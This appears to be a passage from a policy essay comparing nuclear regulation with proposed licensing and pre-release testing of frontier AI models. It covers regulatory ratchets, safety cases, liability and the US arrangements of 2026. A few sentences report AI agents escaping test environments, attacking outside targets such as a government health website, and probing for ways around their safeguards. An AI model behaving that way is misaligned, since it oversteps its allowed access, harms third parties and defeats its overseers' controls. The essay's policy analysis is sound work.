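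He wanted companies to test models thoroughly before release, monitor them in use, and adopt responsible scaling policies, which commit a company to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. He compared METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, with Underwriters Laboratories, which began devising standards for electrical parts and building materials in the late nineteenth century. He gave the Underwriters Laboratories engineers much of the credit for the decline in fires.

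Crawford accepts testing before release but rejects a government veto over release. He doesn't say what should happen when a model fails a test and the company wants to release it anyway. Fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories and relied on its findings, which gave manufacturers a strong reason to submit their products. METR would need similar backing, from insurers or from courts enforcing liability, before a bad result could cost a company much.

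### The chain from reactors to AI

The following rough version of the warning combines these essays with the review and fills in the gaps, since none of the essays sets it out in full.

The comparison begins with public fear. People who feared atomic bombs and fallout came to fear power plants too, even though the plants cannot explode like bombs. People who fear a machine takeover may likewise come to see danger in a program that tutors children in algebra. Crawford noticed in 2023 that once the public had seen AI work, it needed almost no persuading that AI was a threat.

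Then experts adopt a method that counts every risk, however small. Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, any amount of radiation carries some risk of death. Crawford repeats a story from the nuclear engineer Ted Rockwell about a forklift at an Idaho laboratory that dribbled slightly radioactive water along a road. Workers dug up a strip two feet wide and half a mile long and sent it away for burial. The company that repaved the road mixed in slag from local phosphate plants, which was more radioactive than what the workers had removed.

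The AI counterpart to LNT is multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Suppose a new frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability yet reached, has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. That comes to 8,000 expected deaths, so even a very safe model looks like a serious hazard. Crawford doesn't draw this parallel, but he distrusts attempts to quantify the chance of an AI catastrophe because they go so far beyond the data. Devanney objects to LNT on similar grounds.

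If every small risk counts against a technology, no level of safety is enough. Crawford reads ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") as a standard that tightens whenever nuclear power gets cheaper, though the text of the rule doesn't support him. Requiring AI to be "proven safe" would be worse, because testing can never prove that a model is safe. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. At 100 million uses a day, that still allows up to about 30,000 failures daily, and a regulator could always ask for more tests.

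Calculation can't close the gap either. To get a reactor licensed, engineers list the ways it could melt down and estimate the probability of each step. Devanney complains that different teams get answers that are orders of magnitude apart, and that nobody would have listed the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. A worker checking a seal with a candle accidentally set fire to the control cables, and the plant was shut for a year. An agency that demanded similar proof about an AI model before anyone had used it would be asking for the same kind of forecast.

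The regulator's incentives make all this harder to correct. Suppose that releasing a model brings the public a benefit *B* but has a probability *p* of causing a harm *H*. On average the public gains if

*B > p × H*.

An official who takes the full blame for the harm, but gets credit for only a fraction *c* of the benefit, will approve the release only if

*c × B > p × H*.

If the benefit is $10 billion and the possible harm is $100 billion, the public gains as long as the risk is below 10%. If *c* is one tenth, the official will refuse anything riskier than 1%, and if *c* is zero, the official will refuse anything that carries any risk. Crawford's best illustration comes from the FDA, where a reviewer was ready to recommend a new form of insulin after four months. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look terrible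 if anything went wrong.

Rules then accumulate. An AI law might begin with a few tests for the most dangerous abilities. Legislators would add another after each incident, and nobody would want to be the one who removed a safety test. AI companies in a race might not resist very hard, just as utilities didn't in the 1970s. Crawford also warns that established firms like rules that keep out competitors, and will side with people who sincerely want more safety.

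The last step is stagnation. Nuclear power stalled, and even new reactor designs go back to ideas from the 1960s. If AI stalled in the same way, some medicines and inventions would never arrive, and hardly anyone would miss them because nobody would have seen them.

An opponent of AI licensing could give up everything Devanney says about radiation and still have an argument, because the FDA and the environmental reviews grew slow without anything like LNT or ALARA. The argument would then depend on the claims that officials are blamed for harm but not for delay, and that rules are easier to add than to remove. Crawford has the most evidence for these claims, since he finds the same patterns in several agencies.

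### Khanna, Scholl and others

The argument is much shorter in public debate. In June 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, proposed an independent agency for AI safety like the one for nuclear power, the NRC. Blake Scholl, the founder of Boom Supersonic, replied that the NRC had blocked new nuclear power. Scholl's own company needs prior approval from federal regulators, who must certify its planned airliner before it can carry passengers. That same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to the consulting firm FGS Global (2026).

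The reply is too simple as history, because the NRC licensed a dozen large reactors that utilities never finished. It issued no permits to build new ones for about thirty years before the revival of the 2000s, but hardly any utilities applied. Scholl could answer that utilities had stopped applying because the rules made reactors far too expensive. That claim, which is Devanney's, is easier to defend, but it makes regulation one cause among several.

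On September 10, Khanna (2026) repeated his nuclear analogy and added aviation, calling for an agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes" to certify models before release, with criminal penalties for companies that released models without a certificate. Aviation makes the comparison harder to dismiss, since airliners need approval too and people fly in them every day. Khanna also wanted compulsory insurance and liability for AI agents that act on the open internet. Crawford and Devanney both favor liability too, so they agree with Khanna more than the quarrel over the NRC suggests. On September 11, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cited the NRC as a precedent for an AI commission. By the end of the month, Khanna had gone further with a bill that Stan (2026), in *Civilizational extinction risk*, describes as a ban on self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

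Other writers have used the nuclear comparison more loosely. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* says that the nuclear industry "froze" when state governments began regulating it to satisfy "fears and doomsday fantasies". The passage doesn't cite Crawford or Devanney, and it blames state governments, while they criticize a federal agency. From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress* claims that the NRC has "unilaterally banned" new nuclear plants for 50 years, then warns that old regulation is tangling up AI. The claim about the ban is false, since two new reactors are running in Georgia, and the article doesn't cite Crawford or Devanney for it.

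The investor Peter Thiel both blames regulators for the failure of nuclear power and warns against regulating AI. Techdirt's *DOGE Goes Nuclear* counts him and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among the most powerful people who blame regulators for the lack of new reactors, and notes that both have investments of their own. In a religious essay that Fortune (2026) reported on in July, Thiel imagines an Antichrist who uses fear of AI, climate change and nuclear war to justify sweeping regulation. He draws on a pope and a Russian novella of 1900 for this idea, rather than on Devanney's cost curves. People were blaming regulators for the failure of nuclear power decades before Devanney wrote, so the idea was available without his book or Crawford's review.

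### The same history as a case for stopping AI

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, accepts much of this history and draws the opposite lesson. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), he asks readers to imagine telling someone in 1978 that the United States would start no new nuclear plant and finish it until 2023. Only five years earlier, the government had expected reactors to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. The listener might well guess that a nuclear war or an economic collapse lay ahead. In fact, Heninger says, a regulatory ratchet made new plants uneconomical, and the rest of society carried on. (He admits that the dates flatter his point, since one reactor begun in 1973 opened in 2016.)

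Heninger is answering people who think stopping AI would itself end in disaster. The blogger Scott Alexander gave a more than 50% chance that without AI, "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century. Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, who both write about AI risk, argued that a lasting ban would need a world government or a global police state to enforce it. Heninger thinks ordinary national rules could mostly be enough, because inventors cluster in a few cities, and when regulation destroys a cluster, it usually doesn't re-form abroad. His examples are human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, and research on cooling the climate artificially. Rules or opposition have held back both without a police state.

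Heninger concedes that AI differs in some ways, since researchers can work from anywhere and anyone can copy a finished model. But training a frontier model takes many chips, which only a few companies can make, so governments can monitor the chips. Better algorithms might eventually make so many chips unnecessary, though he expects algorithmic progress to slow once money and talent move elsewhere. Most of his historical cases lasted about 50 years, and he doesn't claim that we can learn much from them about a ban lasting a thousand.

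Heninger's argument depends on the history being true even more than the opponents' warning does. Their warning holds if regulation only made reactors much more expensive, but his argument requires that regulation can stop a technology that companies badly want to build. If weak demand and cheap gas caused much of the decline, nuclear power is a poor test of that, because by the end utilities didn't want many reactors anyway. China also kept building them. Heninger replies that China is using old designs, and that copying a technology is easier than inventing one. This reply helps him if the danger comes from AI systems nobody has invented yet, but not if it comes from systems that others can already copy.

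Heninger and Crawford agree that a ratchet can nearly halt a technology while the rest of the economy keeps growing, and Heninger grants that the nuclear ratchet probably slowed American growth. But Crawford thinks progress is fragile and its benefits are the main thing at stake, so he sees a stalled technology as a failure of policy. Heninger would accept decades of slower growth to avoid a risk of extinction, because he thinks our descendants would live well enough without advanced AI. Their disagreement is partly about facts, namely how likely AI is to kill everyone and how bad a future without it would be. But two people who agreed on both could still differ on how much prosperity to give up for a given reduction in the chance of extinction, and they couldn't settle that by studying the history of nuclear power.

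## Whether the nuclear lesson carries over to AI

Crawford and Heninger both assume that AI would respond to regulation much as nuclear power did. Many researchers have compared the two technologies, but few have examined that assumption. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern bombs, arms races and treaties, and only about seven deal with safety rules within one country. These tend to treat the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as models to adapt, and Hatz doesn't mention any of them discussing how the NRC's rules affected the price of electricity.

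Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even when the two things differ a good deal, replying to critics who often dismiss the nuclear comparison because AI is software with thousands of uses. An analogy can supply concepts such as deterrence, make a bold proposal respectable, or warn against a policy that failed. Crawford's argument is a warning, and Hatz thinks a warning requires less similarity between the two cases than copying a policy does. It still requires some, because if regulation made reactors expensive in a way that couldn't happen to AI, we can learn little from the history of reactors about what AI rules would cost.

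### Proposals for nuclear-style oversight

Heidy Khlaaf, who later co-wrote the AI Now report that defended LNT, argued in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023) for licensing AI and requiring safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might claim that a model won't help a novice make a pathogen, break that claim into smaller ones about what information the model contains and which requests it refuses, and attach test results to each. The developer has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it. Khlaaf did not base her proposal on the risk of extinction, which she considered "hypothetical and unproven."

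Safety cases don't have to lead to the endless demands that Crawford fears. Some researchers in Hatz's review want developers to show that particular risks stay below thresholds set in advance. With a fixed threshold, unlike with ALARA, a company can know when it has done enough. But it is hard to show that a model meets the threshold, because testing alone can rule out only fairly common failures.

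David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. He wanted "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" for frontier models (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Since the start of the summer, AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked outside targets. Robinson blamed "the speed and flexibility with which people operate" (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

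Robinson was mainly describing how a laboratory should work, despite Chen's headline. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) traces his complaint to the company's culture, not to a missing rule. Crawford could accept nearly all of what Robinson said, since it involves no government veto.

Redundancy may also protect AI less well than it protects reactors. If two safeguards each fail independently once in 100 times, both fail once in 10,000. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, both fail about once in 900 times. Nuclear engineers learned this at Browns Ferry, where one fire burned the cables of several safety systems. Unlike a reactor, an AI agent can also look for ways around its safeguards, and a trick that defeats one may defeat the next.

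Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, goes further than Robinson by proposing a new agency, but he is cautious about its powers. He would let it investigate companies, require regular reports, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He says it "might" have licensing authority, but that this is not clear. Without that authority, it would lack the feature of the NRC that Crawford most dislikes. The commission would generally have to weigh costs against benefits, and courts could review its rules.

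Sunstein would like five commissioners whom the president could not easily fire, but he doubts that the Supreme Court would now allow it. He suggests that the president could publicly promise to leave them alone, but admits that nobody could enforce the promise. This is a serious weakness, because an agency can change its emphasis quickly when the White House wants it to, as the NRC recently did.

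The nuclear industry also offers a model of self-regulation. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 Live Science article, Bhardwaj calls AI companies hostages of one another because one firm's recklessness can damage them all. American utilities drew the same conclusion after Three Mile Island and founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades each plant. But the institute has always had the backing of the NRC, which can shut plants down. The institute's inspectors criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and the owner made serious changes only after the NRC shut the plant in 1987.

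### Building a model and building a reactor

If AI failed exactly as nuclear power did, legislators would keep changing the rules, and companies would have to stop large training runs halfway through. AI would become too expensive to compete with human workers. By the time the government relented, the experts would have left and nobody would remember how to build a model at a reasonable cost. Even if regulation did a great deal to make nuclear power uncompetitive, that doesn't make this sequence likely for AI.

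One reason is that interest adds little to the cost of an AI model. Interest at 10% raises the cost of a 13-year reactor build to about twice its overnight cost, by the formula used earlier. The same rate raises the cost of a four-month training run to 1.02 times its original cost, and holding the finished model back for another year adds about 11%.

But a model loses its value much faster than a reactor does. A reactor that opens a year late can still run for sixty years. If a frontier model can sell at a premium for six months before something better appears, a 30-day wait uses up a sixth of that time, and a review lasting several years, like the NRC's, would leave the company with nothing worth selling. Regulators could therefore do great harm to AI without making it much more expensive to build. The loss is smaller if officials test a model while the company is still doing its own final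 checks, or if competitors have to wait too, though foreign competitors might not have to.

Each reactor needs its own crews and inspections, whereas a company can run a finished AI model on as many chips as it can afford and spread the cost of approval across all its users. A $100 million review would cost $1 per user for a model with 100 million users, but $10,000 per user for a startup with 10,000. Expensive approval would therefore be more likely to protect the largest AI companies than to destroy the industry, which is one of the things Crawford fears.

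Backfitting, or adding safeguards after release, is easy for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because engineers can make the change once for every user. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone may have a copy, and nobody can make them all install the change. Approval before release therefore matters more for these models. Data centers are the part of AI most like a reactor, because they cost billions of dollars and take years to build. A new rule restricting training runs could leave some of them idle.

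### A hazard with no agreed upper limit

The dispute over radiation is about extrapolating from good evidence on larger doses to small ones, and nobody thinks that 1 millisievert could kill a large share of the people who receive it. With AI, people are extrapolating from laboratory tests and minor incidents to a catastrophe that has never happened, and they disagree about whether it could kill a few thousand people or everyone.

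The value of an AI safety rule depends heavily on how bad the worst accident could be. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion a year. The NRC values preventing a death at about $10 million, so by that standard the rule must prevent 1,000 expected deaths a year to justify its cost. If the worst accident could kill 10,000 people, the rule has to cut the yearly chance of that accident by 10 percentage points. A cut of one in 8 million is enough if the accident could kill all 8 billion people.

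So a rule as strict as the nuclear ones could be sensible for AI even if it is foolish for radiation. But no experiment could show whether a rule had lowered the risk by one in 8 million, and the same arithmetic would justify almost any rule. The arithmetic also leaves out deaths that AI might prevent, for instance by speeding up medical research.

Crawford refuses to put a probability on such events. In their exchange of letters, he and Collier discuss this as Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty to which nobody can attach probabilities. Collier also doubts single numbers for the chance of doom, partly because people use them for quite different outcomes. But she thinks most of the worrying arguments are based on what present systems do and cover only the next few years or decades. She says that calling the risk unknowable means claiming we can't predict anything about AI progress,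 which she doesn't believe. She is right that refusing to estimate a risk is no reason to treat it as small.

In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Daniel Carpenter treats this uncertainty as a problem for regulators. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's power over drugs. Drug reviewers usually know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have statistics on how often they occur. AI regulators would need what he calls "speculative pathology", in which imagining what could go wrong is at least as important as estimating how likely it is. Otherwise they may assume that the worst thing they have seen is the worst that can happen. Nuclear history also shows the drawback of this approach, since the instant pipe break that Devanney considers impossible was an imagined scenario too.

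The size of the worst case also weakens Crawford's preferred alternative, liability. Liability deters a company only up to the amount it and its insurers can pay, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. The history of nuclear power doesn't provide a real test of liability, because Congress capped the industry's liability for accidents in 1957.

### What an accident would do

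Some supporters of AI safety rules draw the opposite lesson from nuclear power. A 2025 article in the law and policy journal Just Security argues that accidents did the most to stall nuclear power, and that one large AI disaster could do the same to AI. More than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but by 1984 nearly two-thirds opposed it. The article cites a statistical analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72% drop in reactor construction worldwide. It adds that countries were over 90% less likely to build plants after Chernobyl than before.

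These figures probably overstate the effect of the accidents, since nuclear power's troubles began well before 1979. But the argument still works if accidents were only part of the cause. If rules delay AI by six months and a disaster would stall it for twenty years, the rules save time on average as long as they cut the chance of disaster by more than 2.5 percentage points.

The argument is weakest on whether the rules would prevent the disaster. Three Mile Island was licensed, but years of review had not prepared its operators for a stuck valve and misleading instruments. However, instead of prior approval, the article proposes having government experts test the most advanced models and creating a central system for reporting AI incidents, which would let officials write narrow rules rather than broad ones after a scare. Crawford has no obvious reason to object to either proposal.

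The AI incidents of 2026 give some idea of how the public and companies respond to smaller accidents. Bhardwaj mentions one of them, an AI agent's attack on an Australian government health website. The incidents led to resignations and calls for a slowdown, and Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model, Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests. None of this has stalled AI. Hundreds of millions of people use AI directly, which was never true of reactors, so they may be slower to turn against it than the public was to turn against nuclear power. But none of the incidents killed large numbers of people, so we can't infer from them what a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would do.

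### Aviation and the limits of prior approval

Collier concedes Crawford's main historical point, calling the overregulation of American nuclear power "a terrible policy mistake", though she thinks people's fear grew out of reasonable worries about weapons and fallout. She can "easily see" warnings about AI causing a similar overreaction, because it is hard to control how strongly the public responds. But she thinks competent, knowledgeable agencies can be good for an industry, citing aviation as an example.

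She doesn't say why aviation turned out better, but there are some likely reasons. The FAA approves an airliner's design once and the manufacturer can then build thousands of copies, whereas American utilities kept building plants that differed from one another. Airlines also make millions of flights a year, so investigators learn from many small failures. Passengers buy more tickets when they trust the system. AI resembles aviation in most of these respects, since developers copy one model many times and can observe billions of uses.

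AI companies release new models every few months, while certifying a new airliner takes years, and the design may then stay in production for decades. Aviation also shows the danger of a regulator relying too heavily on the company it oversees. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. American regulators grounded the plane for 20 months, but people kept flying in other models. An AI regulator without enough experts of its own would also be tempted to let companies check themselves.

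According to Carpenter, prior approval can work only if the regulator knows what the product is, who is responsible for it, and when someone is developing or testing a new one. Reactors meet these conditions easily, because nobody can build one in secret. Drugs mostly meet them too, but AI often doesn't. A small team can cheaply modify a frontier model, and it is unclear whether the result is a new product that needs its own approval. Requiring approval for every variant would leave inspectors with too many models to examine any of them well, while requiring it only for the originals could let a dangerous variant escape review. A model's developer and deployer may also be different companies, and models may eventually build other models.

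In other ways, frontier AI suits approval better. Carpenter thinks high costs may leave the field to a few large companies that a regulator could watch and that could afford to comply. A drug company with more products on the way has good reason to be honest with the FDA, because it will soon need another approval. An AI company that releases several models a year would have even more reason. Carpenter also suspects governments can reverse AI rules more easily than most other rules, so they could try parts of an approval system and drop what fails. Crawford's regulatory ratchet is a strong objection to this. The NRC took decades to propose deleting ALARA, and did so only after an order from the president.

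Others doubt that the industry will stay so concentrated. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued against an NRC for AI because tens of firms and countries already develop AI. Carpenter's conditions suggest a narrower regime than either side usually has in mind. It would cover new models from the few companies that can afford the largest training runs and leave most other AI to ordinary law.

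### American oversight in 2026

The United States now has something close to prior approval for AI models, without having created an agency to grant it. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to set up a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. A Just Security article that month predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt to require permits without a law authorizing them.

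The Commerce Department's June 12 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on export-control law, which Congress has largely exempted from the usual court review. Anthropic then withdrew both models until July 1. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this should not become "the long-term default".

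Critics on the left and right describe the result in nearly the same words. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, says the framework is voluntary "in name only". Lawfare made a similar case in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In early November it was still refusing to release information about it, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

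The arrangement shares the NRC's most important power, since officials can keep a product off the market before it has harmed anyone. It lacks most of the rest:

| | NRC licensing | Oversight of frontier models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Atomic Energy Act | Voluntary framework, with export controls in reserve |
| Standard for approval | Published rules | Unpublished |
| Time taken | Several years | Weeks so far |
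| Ways to challenge a decision | Hearings and courts | No published procedure |
| New demands after approval | Must pass the backfitting rule | No published limit |

The delays have been far shorter than those in nuclear licensing, so the feared stagnation has not happened. But while utilities in the 1970s could read the rules, though these kept changing, a company planning a release can't find out what standard its model must meet. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called this an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reports, and complained that the government had not hired the experts it needed.

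These events complicate Crawford's advice to avoid creating an agency. An administration that opposed AI regulation still blocked releases once it believed a model threatened national security. A commission like Sunstein's, with published rules and a duty to weigh costs, might restrain officials more than the present arrangement. Crawford could reply that a president can end an informal arrangement in a day, while an agency would probably remain after the fears that led to its creation had faded.
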